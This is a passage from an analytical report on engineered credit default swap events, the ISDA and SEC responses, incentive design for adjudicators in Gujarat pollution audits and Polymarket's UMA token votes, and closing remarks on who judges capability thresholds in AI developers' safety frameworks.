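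Selvaggio was probably right that traders can put a price on the risk, but that would make the price less useful. By the end of 2017, according to Solus, the price of protection on Hovnanian implied an almost certain default while its bonds traded near face value. The swap price correctly reflected the deal, but it would have badly misled a bank that used it to judge whether Hovnanian could repay a loan. Companies with no plans for such a deal might also pay more to borrow, because their lenders would face higher prices for ordinary protection.

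Disclosure lets new traders adjust their prices but does little for someone who has already sold protection. Solus had been selling protection since November 2016, and Hovnanian did not announce the terms until 28 December 2017. GSO and Hovnanian had also been negotiating under a confidentiality agreement since October, so GSO, which was arranging the default, was best able to judge the risk of one. Hovnanian's offering document did reveal that GSO was a net buyer of protection, but according to K&L Gates, Hovnanian does not appear to have disclosed the $333 million figure.

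Fletcher accepts that borrowers gain and that the swap traders' gains and losses cancel out. She objects to the harm to outsiders, through less informative prices, weaker trust in the market and costs to investors who hold no swaps. This is a better reason for intervention than Solus's losses, because the outsiders never agreed to the contract. But the size of that harm is uncertain. Carruzzo and colleagues found little market reaction to Codere and iHeart, and only a few companies are both desperate enough and suitably financed to make such deals.

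US law has since moved towards the critics' position. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule on such conduct in 2010 but, as GSO pointed out in 2018, had not adopted it. The Commission adopted a revised version, Rule 9j-1, in June 2023. It prohibits manipulating the price or value of a swap on a single company, including the payments under it. According to Skadden's *SEC Adopts Rules To Prohibit Fraud Related to Security-Based Swaps* (2023), liability requires intent or recklessness, and one of the Commission's examples was a protection buyer who works with a borrower to trigger a payout. Fletcher's 2019 conclusion that such deals probably escaped the manipulation laws predates the rule and is no longer decisive.

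Rule 9j-1 took effect on 29 August 2023, but its limits are disputed. Peirce (2023), a member of the Commission, called the provision on manufactured credit events overbroad, and the LSTA, a trade body for the loan market, complained that it was unclear. A bank that has hedged a loan with a credit default swap may refuse to extend the loan because the borrower is failing, because the swap will pay, or both. A court applying the rule has to determine the bank's reason, but the committee does not.

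## Rewriting the definition of default to exclude engineered events

Since January 2020, when an amendment to the standard swap definitions took effect, the committee has also had to consider why a payment was missed. A missed payment now triggers a swap on a company only if it has some link to a decline in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The definition of a restructuring already contained a similar condition.

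### From a board statement to a contract term

In April 2018, ISDA's board criticized narrowly tailored defaults but defended the old approach. ISDA (2018) said that because the committees could not weigh intent or good faith, their process was objective and predictable and they could decide quickly. The board still asked its staff to consult the market on changing the definitions.

A working group produced a draft in March 2019. ISDA (2019) conceded that nobody can observe the cause of a default directly, so the committee would have to infer it somewhat subjectively. The working group saw an advantage in this, because an investor who is unsure of the ruling has less reason to pay for a staged default. In the earlier example, a fund has to spend $60 million on a cheap loan to the company and collects $150 million if the ruling is favourable. With a 95% chance of a favourable ruling, it can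 expect a profit of $82.5 million. If the new test cuts that chance to 30%, it can expect to lose $15 million.

ISDA published the final text in July 2019. Existing contracts changed only if both sides agreed, so in September ISDA opened a protocol, a document that lets many firms amend their contracts with one another by signing once. According to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020), more than 1,300 firms had signed by 24 January 2020, and the amendments took effect three days later. They apply to swaps on companies but not on governments.

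Firms that did not sign could cause the kind of mismatch the committees were created to prevent. After a staged default, a dealer might have to pay a fund that had not signed but collect nothing from an insurer that had. In a joint update with other US and UK regulators, the CFTC (2019) told firms to consider the risks of trading with anyone who had not signed.

### The new test

Under ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, a missed payment counts only if it directly or indirectly resulted from, or caused, a decline in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. A company that misses a payment because it has run out of cash meets the test. A sound company that misses one through a clerical error also meets it if the error lets its lenders call in their loans and so damages its finances. Poor finances alone are not enough, because the committee must find a causal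 link between them and the missed payment.

The guidance attached to the definition lists signs for and against such a link. The table groups them by subject:

| Subject | Suggests a staged default | Suggests a genuine default |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for not paying | A deal with an essential purpose of making the swaps pay | The company could not refinance its debts |
| Finances | Enough cash to pay, and no technical or clerical cause | Announced distress or debt talks, or restructuring advisers already hired |
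| Who was owed the money | Affiliates, or others unlikely to enforce the debt | Several different holders |
| Timing | The company pays soon after the grace period ends | The payment date is original, or changed well beforehand |
| Consequences | Other lenders gain no general right to early repayment | Other debts fall due or go unpaid, or the company goes bankrupt |
| New debt | The deal includes a cheap new bond or a large amount of new debt | No entry |
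| Supervision | No entry | A court or independent insolvency official oversees the process |

None of these signs is decisive, and the guidance does not weight them. If a case has signs of both kinds, the committee must assess them in light of the test's purpose and the wider context.

The committee has no duty to investigate, and it may presume that the link exists unless the evidence before it suggests otherwise. This spares ordinary buyers of protection from having to prove why a company ran out of money, but a protection seller who suspects a staged default has to find evidence the committee can use. The terms of GSO's loan to Codere were in a private agreement. If there were no public evidence of a similar loan, the committee could presume that the default was genuine.

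The guidance also accepts some defaults that a company arranges to trigger swaps on its debt. A creditor that has hedged its loan may vote against a rescue that would reduce the value of its protection. If the company would otherwise probably go bankrupt, it can agree to miss a payment so that the creditor's swaps pay out and the creditor supports the rescue. The guidance treats such a deal as mainly serving the rescue. Agreements in which creditors simply give a struggling company time to negotiate will rarely fail the test either.

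### Codere, iHeart and Hovnanian under the new test

Hovnanian's planned default would almost certainly not count as a default under the rewritten definition. The company had plenty of cash, had struck a deal with GSO that included a cheap new bond, and was going to withhold $1.04 million from its own subsidiary.

iHeart's default would probably fail too, although nobody is known to have arranged it for the swaps, because the company paid its outside noteholders in full and withheld money only from a subsidiary. Protection buyers could argue that iHeart did this to manage its enormous debts, which would be an indirect link to its financial condition.

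Whether Codere's default would be excluded is arguable. The loan terms and the payment a few days after the deadline suggest it was staged, but the company was already trying to restructure and owed the interest to outside bondholders. Kramer Levin thought Codere would probably have defaulted soon anyway. The exception for rescues might also apply if GSO's loan was part of a genuine effort to save the company.

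### Russian Railways

The committees have published at least one ruling that applies the test by name. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian Railways missed an interest payment on a loan financed by a SFr250 million bond. According to Railway Technology, the company tried to pay, but the money did not reach investors because of legal and compliance obligations in the banking network.

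A test based on creditworthiness was hard to apply here because sanctions had stopped a payment that the borrower apparently wanted to make. The EMEA Determinations Committee nevertheless found that a failure to pay had occurred on 28 March. In its statement, the committee said it had considered the 2019 guidance and concluded that the requirement was satisfied, but it gave no reasons. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees recorded the vote as 14 to 0.

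The committee could have reached that answer by relying on the general presumption, by finding that the missed payment itself damaged the company's credit, or by applying the guidance's separate presumption for defaults caused by legal obstacles such as exchange controls. These grounds would lead to different results in later cases. If the committee relied on a presumption, for example, a borrower that could prove it had ample cash might avoid a credit event.

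No published ruling appears to have refused a payout because of the test. Peirce (2023) argued in *Flexibility at the Expense of Clarity*, her dissent from the SEC's manipulation rule, that the protocol had eliminated much of the destructive behaviour simply by making success less certain. She also cited a commenter who called such strategies "extremely infrequent". This evidence is consistent with deterrence, but engineered defaults were also rare before the amendment. Hovnanian's plan had already collapsed in 2018, after the CFTC's warning and Solus's lawsuit, so the new definition cannot fully explain why engineered defaults are rare.

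### Cheap bonds in the auction

The amendments also reduce the profit from creating a cheap bond for settlement, whatever caused the default. To settle $10 million of protection, a buyer has to deliver bonds with $10 million of outstanding principal. Previously, a bond that traded at 32 cents on the dollar only because it paid little interest and matured in 22 years could count at full face value and cause every swap to settle at that price.

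A bond now counts for less if bankruptcy law would reduce its holder's claim because it was issued at a low price. If the law would not reduce the claim, a fallback applies to most bonds issued for less than 95% of the amount due at maturity. Such a bond counts at its issue price on the first day, and the amount rises in a straight line to face value at maturity. A 20-year bond issued at 50 cents on the dollar therefore counts as 50 cents on the first day and 75 cents after ten years. If it defaulted on the first day while still trading at 50 cents, its auction price would be 50 ÷ 50, or 100%, and the swaps would pay nothing.

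Hovnanian issued its 2040 notes in exchange for old notes, so investors paid no cash for them. In an exchange, the fallback uses the principal of the old debt as the price of the new debt. If investors receive several new bonds, somebody has to divide that principal among the bonds, taking account of their interest rates, maturities and other terms.

The division can change the payout by tens of millions of dollars. Hovnanian's investors gave up $170.2 million of old notes for cash, 13.5% notes and the 2040 notes. Suppose the 13.5% notes count at their full $90.6 million. The rule does not mention cash, so the table shows the result with and without subtracting the $26.5 million that investors received. It uses the market price of 32.3 cents that Kramer Levin recorded for the 2040 notes and GSO's reported $333 million of protection:

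| Method | What $1 of the 2040 notes counts for | Auction price | GSO's payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full face value | $1.00 | 32% | $226 million |
| Fallback, cash not subtracted | $0.88 | 37% | $211 million |
| Fallback, cash subtracted | $0.59 | 55% | $151 million |

Even the lowest of these payouts is far above the roughly $60 million that GSO would have received without the 2040 notes. Assigning more of the old principal to the 13.5% notes would reduce the payout further. Under the matching rule change by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, a simple majority can choose the method for dividing the principal, but the final amount needs 80% of the votes. On a committee of 11, six firms could therefore choose a method that suits their own positions, provided they persuaded three more to accept the result.

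### Predictability against discretion

A mechanical trigger lets traders predict the ruling, which also helps anyone who wants to stage the event. Under the old definition, GSO could plan a missed payment of $1.04 million because it knew the threshold was $1 million. Under the new one, GSO would also have to persuade the committee that the missed payment was linked to Hovnanian's financial condition.

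A member with money at stake can also exploit the freedom to look beyond the amount and the date. Suppose a struggling retailer with $200 million in the bank skips a $15 million interest payment to save cash for talks with its creditors. To vote "no" under the old test, a member that had sold protection would have had to deny that the payment was due and unpaid. Now it can point out that the company had the money. The announced debt talks and the many unpaid bondholders should outweigh that argument, but three such members out of 11 could still prevent a "yes" and send the case to outside lawyers. A committee full of protection buyers could also use this freedom to presume that a suspicious default was genuine if the public evidence was thin.

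Law firms objected to this discretion in 2019. Jones Day's *ISDA's CDS Consultation* warned that it would make the committees' process more subjective and uncertain, and A&O Shearman's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* called it a significant departure from current practice. The draft they criticized already contained the list of signs and the presumption in favour of a payout, so most of the uncertainty would fall on suspicious defaults. This answers the objection reasonably well in the typical case, where a company has announced its distress and stopped paying many creditors, but less well where the signs conflict. The Ardagh panel preferred a clear rule to a test of degree, but a panel reviewing a missed payment could not do the same, because under the guidance it has to weigh the signs.

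The test may also be weakest for the companies most likely to take part in a scheme. Kramer Levin observed in 2018 that every engineered default so far had involved a company in financial difficulty. A sound company can usually borrow in simpler ways. A fund could argue that the company accepted the deal only because it was short of money, and that the default therefore resulted "indirectly" from its financial condition.

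The requirement for a causal link and the instruction to consider the test's purpose partly answer the fund's argument, but the wording does not fully rule it out. The guidance describes staged defaults as ones that do not result "primarily" from a deterioration, whereas the definition requires only a direct or indirect link. A committee that followed the guidance closely would probably reject a scheme like Hovnanian's, but one that relied on the definition alone might not.

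### What the amendment leaves out

The new test applies only to failures to pay. It has no effect on a bankruptcy that follows a creditor's lawsuit, as in the Windstream case, or on a protection seller who keeps a company from defaulting until the swaps expire. Quinn Emanuel's *ISDA’s Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019) criticized the draft for ignoring schemes by protection sellers, citing RadioShack and McClatchy. The law firm had represented an investor that fought the Hovnanian deal, but its criticism is still correct, because a stricter test for defaults cannot help a buyer if the seller has prevented the default.

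Quinn Emanuel suggested making restructuring a standard credit event in North America, as it already is for European companies. Buyers might then collect when a troubled company changed the terms of its debt without missing a payment. The firm acknowledged that the difficulty of deciding what counts as a restructuring might outweigh the benefit. The Ardagh dispute later illustrated that difficulty. The change would also do little about rescue loans that leave the old debts unchanged.

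### Policing the schemes instead

Regulators can punish people who stage or prevent a default without changing what the committee decides. In a joint statement in June 2019, the heads of the US and UK agencies promised to work together on ways to address opportunistic strategies and left open the option of acting separately. In September they welcomed ISDA's protocol but warned that it would not address many of their concerns. By December they had brought no definitive case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Regulatory Scrutiny of Manufactured Credit Events* (2019).

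The SEC's Rule 9j-1 of 2023 covers more schemes than the ISDA amendment does. Alston & Bird (2023) considered its ban on manipulating a swap's price or payments the most groundbreaking part of the rule. Peirce quotes the SEC as saying that the ban covers actions taken for the purpose of "avoiding or causing" a payment, so it can apply to a protection seller's rescue loan as well as a buyer's bribe. SEC investigators can also demand private emails and loan agreements that the committee would never see.

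But an investigation may take years, while the swap market needs an answer in days or weeks. A fine does not by itself return the money to the sellers who paid. The threat of enforcement may also deter useful loans. Peirce warned that the SEC would examine a lender who rescued a failing company more closely than one who let it collapse.

Better information about who holds large positions would make policing and pricing easier. Hovnanian's investors apparently did not know the size of GSO's position. Jones Day's *SEC Adopts Two Rules for Security-Based Swaps But Not Proposed Rule 10B-1* (2023) reports that the SEC proposed a rule on reporting large positions but did not adopt it with Rule 9j-1.

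### Paying for whatever the bond becomes

Changing the payout can also make some manoeuvres less profitable. Asset-package delivery lets a protection buyer deliver whatever a bond turned into during a restructuring, such as shares, cash or a new bond. In the Ardagh example with invented prices, €10 million of protection paid about €7.7 million if the shares counted and €1 million if only the second-lien notes did. To get the higher payout without a right to deliver the shares, buyers needed the committee to date the credit event before the unsecured notes disappeared and then use its discretion in their favour. With that right, they could expect about €7.7 million whether the event was dated 7 October or 12 November.

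Members of the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee discussed the idea in April 2026. Its supporters wanted settlement to depend less on technical distinctions about when a credit event occurs. One member asked whether the market should revise the definition of the event instead, but others thought that unnecessary if the payout was right. Members also discussed starting with riskier European companies and introducing the change at the March 2027 roll, one of the regular dates when the market moves to a new set of standard contracts. By July, the committee had widened the study to all standard European corporate swaps and potentially to North American ones.

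Parties would still have some reason to argue about dates after the change, because protection that expired before the credit event would still pay nothing. *Ardagh CDS outcome satisfies some, but presents more questions*, an article on Risk.net, reports that traders and lawyers were divided over the Ardagh outcome, with some worried that it would strengthen protection buyers' position. The change also would not have stopped GSO's plan for Hovnanian, which relied on a small missed payment and a cheap bond that still existed.

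## Changing who appoints and pays the adjudicator: assigned auditors and token voters

Under the new definition of default, the same trading firms still decided whether a default had occurred. Two systems outside the swap market show what can happen when someone else appoints and pays the adjudicator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator worked with economists to change who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants. On Polymarket, an online exchange for bets on news events, anyone who buys a cryptocurrency token called UMA can vote on how to settle a disputed bet.

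### Auditors hired by the plants they inspect

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The auditor measures pollution in three seasons and sends the results to the regulator, which can fine a plant, close it or order its electricity cut off. Under the ordinary rules, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

Under the scheme, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year and could lose their certificates for false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the reports were unreliable despite these safeguards. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably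 not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, measured against the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

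Ordinary auditors reported 73% of particulate readings (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) as just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it, and only 7% as above it. Re-checks at the same group of plants found 19% just under the limit and 59% above it. Under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in re-checks. The new rules therefore reduced false reporting but did not end it.

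Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut that to about 5%.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have switched on their filters for the day, a small engineered event. That could explain part of the gap between the audits and the surprise re-checks, but it can hardly explain why so many readings fell just under the limit or why auditors charged less than the measurements cost.

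In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

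The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or ordered disconnection in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Which part of the reform worked

Random assignment, central payment and re-checks began together at the same plants, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution in the reformed group then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible for it at once, so another change at that time could have contributed.

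Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts business even when someone re-checks a sample of the work. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them.

Market participants supported only part of a similar package in the 2024 consultation on the swap committees, backing independent members but not the levy or the compliance audits. The Gujarat results give no evidence that independent appointment alone is enough, though they don't prove that independent members would fail without secure funding and checks.

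The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300.

### How token holders settle a bet

A Polymarket contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The operator leaves disputed outcomes to holders of UMA tokens. According to NexusFi, a trading website, and the documentation in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the process works like this:

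1. A proposer reports the outcome and posts a bond, usually $750.
2. Anyone can dispute the report within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to a vote.
4. People who have staked UMA tokens, meaning locked them up in the system, vote in secret. Each token carries equal weight, and the votes become public afterwards.
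5. Voters on the losing side, and holders who did not vote, forfeit some of their tokens to voters on the winning side.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that traders dispute only about 1.5% of proposals and that a vote takes two to four days, which is faster than most swap rulings.

Stakers also earn a regular payment in new tokens however they vote, so their incentive to vote carefully comes from the transfer in the last step, which rewards agreement with the winning side. If voters expect one another to look for the truth, the truth is the natural answer to agree on. But the system has no separate way to check whether the result is true, and nobody can appeal it.

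### What it costs to control the vote

UMA relies on an economic condition for its security: buying 65% of the tokens must cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting the vote. In symbols, if the voting tokens are worth W and the possible gain is G:

0.65 × W > G

Suppose the voting tokens are worth $20 million, so that control of the vote costs $13 million. Once the true outcome of a market is clear, contracts on the wrong outcome trade for almost nothing, and an attacker buys enough of them to gain $8 million if the vote goes the wrong way. The condition holds because control costs more than the attacker would gain.

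The attack can still be profitable because the attacker owns the tokens afterwards. If the false ruling cuts their price by 30%, the attacker loses $3.9 million on them and makes a net profit of $4.1 million. The price would have to fall by more than 61% to eliminate the profit. The same $13 million of tokens can also decide several markets in one round of voting, and with three such markets the attacker could gain $24 million.

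In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the condition on about 3,000 disputed Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, the money riding on the outcome exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. That is under 1%, and an attacker would rarely be able to capture all the money in a market, but attackers can choose which market to target.

Liu and colleagues propose a second stage in which anyone can post a bond to send a suspicious ruling to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer would confiscate the tokens behind a false ruling and use them to compensate the traders who lost. In the example, the attacker would gain $8 million but lose $13 million. They prove that manipulation cannot be profitable in any market their system accepts. The proof assumes the question has a definite answer, and the design depends on the reviewer finding it. Unlike external review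 of swap rulings, this appeal would be open even after a lopsided vote.

### A bribe the attacker never has to pay

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to sway such a vote without buying the tokens. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credited the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack targeted SchellingCoin, a proposed system that relies on people reporting honestly because they expect others to do the same.

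Suppose each voter earns $100 for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises $101 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins:

| A voter's choice | The true answer wins | The false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | $100 | $0 |
| Vote for the false answer, no bribe on offer | $0 | $100 |
| Vote for the false answer, with the bribe on offer | $101 | $100 |

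With the bribe on offer, voting for the false answer pays more in both columns. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 101 voters, the attack would cost the most if it failed with 50 false votes, when the attacker would owe $5,050. A program that holds the money and pays automatically could remove any doubt that the attacker would pay.

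The same method would work against penalties. If a UMA voter expects to forfeit $100 for voting with the losing side, the attacker can promise $101 to cover the loss. Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because the votes become public before the bribe is due. UMA's documentation lists bribery among its known issues.

Some voters would refuse out of honesty, and others because a false ruling would lower the value of their tokens. The second reason is weak for voters who hold few tokens. Newman (2023) showed in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that spreading power among many participants in a blockchain can make a majority cheaper to bribe.

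Suppose 1,000 token voters each hold $10,000 of tokens, and a false ruling would cut the price by 30%. Each would lose $3,000, for a total of $3 million. But if one person's vote changes the chance of that ruling by only one in a thousand, selling it costs that person an expected $3. An attacker could buy all 1,000 votes for little more than $3,000. A single holder with the same $10 million of tokens would bear the whole $3 million loss and would demand at least that much. That holder could also force a false ruling without any bribe, and would profit if they won more than $3 million in bets on it.

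### The disputes of March and July 2025

In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, in a market with about $7 million in trading volume. No agreement had been reached, but somebody proposed "Yes" as the outcome, and after a challenge, token holders confirmed that answer in a vote. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* identifies one "Yes" voter as the account BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was among the five largest stakers.

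Polymarket admitted that the market had settled against its users' expectations but refused to refund them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*. Supporters of UMA denied that this was an attack, and nobody seems to have made a large profit from it. If it was deliberate, the motive may not have been financial, and the security condition offers little protection against someone willing to lose money.

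The July dispute involved far more trading. Traders had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July, and they disagreed about whether one of his outfits counted. Total volume reached $242 million, although that figure counts every trade and so overstates what the vote could redistribute. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes:

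| Date of the disputed proposal | Winning answer | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% |

Losing traders accused large token holders of manipulation and pointed to the many news outlets that had called the outfit a suit. The voters had a reasonable defence, since they had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. But the size of the majority does not show that the answer was right. A voter who thought the outfit was a suit but expected the others to follow the May ruling would have lost tokens by voting honestly.

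In August 2025, UMA began accepting first proposals only from an approved list of users, as reported in The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Anyone could still dispute a proposal. The change addressed a common problem. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 past votes had ended in a ruling that the proposal came too early. The update did not change who voted on disputes that reached the token holders.

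### Voters with bets of their own

More than 1,150 markets went to arbitration between the start of 2026 and mid-May, more than in all of 2025, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026).

Researchers can study conflicts of interest more easily here than in the swap market, where traders' positions are secret. Bets and token votes both appear on public blockchains, although under anonymous accounts. Chepkova describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

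Barron's (2026) found a much higher share in a random sample of 50 disputes from four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet. The two counts may differ because they cover different periods or use different methods to link accounts.

As with swap votes, a match between vote and bet doesn't prove dishonesty, since an honest voter may have bet on the expected answer. A better test would compare voters with and without bets in the same dispute. Still, all 36 matched, so none is an example of a voter putting the evidence ahead of a bet.

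One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on markets while betting on them. Scout said the alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest". The original argument for using interested experts in the swap market was similar but less blunt. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

Voting power is also concentrated in a few wallets. A Bloomberg analysis, summarized in BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes*, covered more than 6,400 wallets that had voted over three years. Nine of them accounted for half of the votes. One person can control several wallets, so fewer than nine people may control those votes.

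The next large dispute, like the Ardagh case, was about timing. Polymarket traders had bet on whether Strategy, the bitcoin-holding company formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. It sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket posted a late clarification of the rules, which one trader blamed for a $500,000 loss (Cross, in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*). The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that "No" won with 98.6% of the voting power. So the operator could still affect the result by interpreting the question, even though it had handed the ruling to token voters.

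*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's dispute process is open to manipulation. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and promised improvements. *Whether Is Not When* (October 2026) still described token holders as deciding disputes.

### Agreement with a majority and agreement with a measurement

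Both systems pay people partly for agreeing with someone else, but they differ in whom the adjudicator has to agree with:

| | Ordinary Gujarat audit | Reformed Gujarat audit | UMA vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the adjudicator | The plant | Researchers, by lottery | Voters appoint themselves by buying tokens |
| What earns more money | A report that pleases the plant | A match with the re-check | A match with the winning side |
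| Who re-checks the answer | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody |

An auditor in the second year of the Gujarat reform could earn more by reporting a violation even if every other auditor would have called the plant clean, whereas a UMA voter who disagreed with all the others would lose tokens. Paying adjudicators to agree with a standard therefore improves accuracy only if that standard is reliable.

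A re-check can supply that standard when somebody can measure the same thing again. An engineer can take a second reading at a chimney, and a second reviewer can confirm whether a company's interest payment arrived. Nobody can measure whether an outfit is a suit or when a restructuring became binding, so a re-check of those questions is only a second opinion. A second opinion from people with no stake could still show whether the first adjudicators lean towards their own interests.

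Random appointment worked in Gujarat because the regulator could require plants to accept the auditor they were assigned. UMA voters are anonymous and decide for themselves whether to take part, so nobody can reliably keep out a trader with a large bet. The swap market is closer to Gujarat, since its participants are identified and its rules already fill some seats on external review panels by lot.

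Adding more voters would not replace these changes. A few large holders can decide UMA's votes, but spreading the tokens among many small holders would make the voters cheaper to bribe. In Gujarat, a single auditor took the readings at each plant, and accuracy still improved once someone other than the plant chose the auditor and re-checked the work.

In Gujarat, however, the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst-paid. That helped change reports on factory pollution, but a swap ruling can be worth more than $200 million to one fund. At that scale, a bonus for accuracy could not match a bribe, so protection would have to come from keeping the parties away from the adjudicator and making a false ruling likely to be caught.

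## Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks and how developers can influence them

The polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors, but the state set the legal limit. An AI developer has more control because it writes the capability threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it. Outside auditors are starting to check this work, but the developer still makes the decision. If it finds that a model has crossed the threshold, it has to pay for safeguards, delay a product or stop training.

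### From a named capability to a safeguard

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in August 2026 followed the four steps of an if-then commitment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes them:

1. **Capability.** The company's frontier safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a broad goal alone.
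2. **Test.** OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra's coding and hacking, and experts assessed the model.
3. **Judgement.** On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.
4. **Consequence.** OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

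Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before the company releases a model broadly, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic also keeps capability thresholds, but since February 2026 its policy has centred on a published list of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models.

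| Developer | Who makes the ruling | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of Risk Reports; staff can report suspected violations |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | No outside body is known to have a right of appeal |

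Each company can also rewrite its own framework. In April 2026, Anthropic's trust, whose members own no shares in the company, gained the right to ask for a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust cannot overturn the ruling. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that company's latest update, calls the update's new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement.

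METR found that all 12 policies it compared cover accountability and how the developer will update them. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven address drawing out a model's full capabilities.

### How a developer can stay below a threshold

Narrow wording can keep a capable model below a capability threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "automating" attacks. A model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work.

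Anthropic's threshold for AI research raised a similar question, because readers were unsure whether it meant that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or the overall pace of AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the overall pace, which is probably harder to reach. If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from added computing power, doubling the researchers' output would speed up progress by only 50%. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. The narrow wording is documented in both cases, but there is no public evidence that either company chose it to exempt a particular model.

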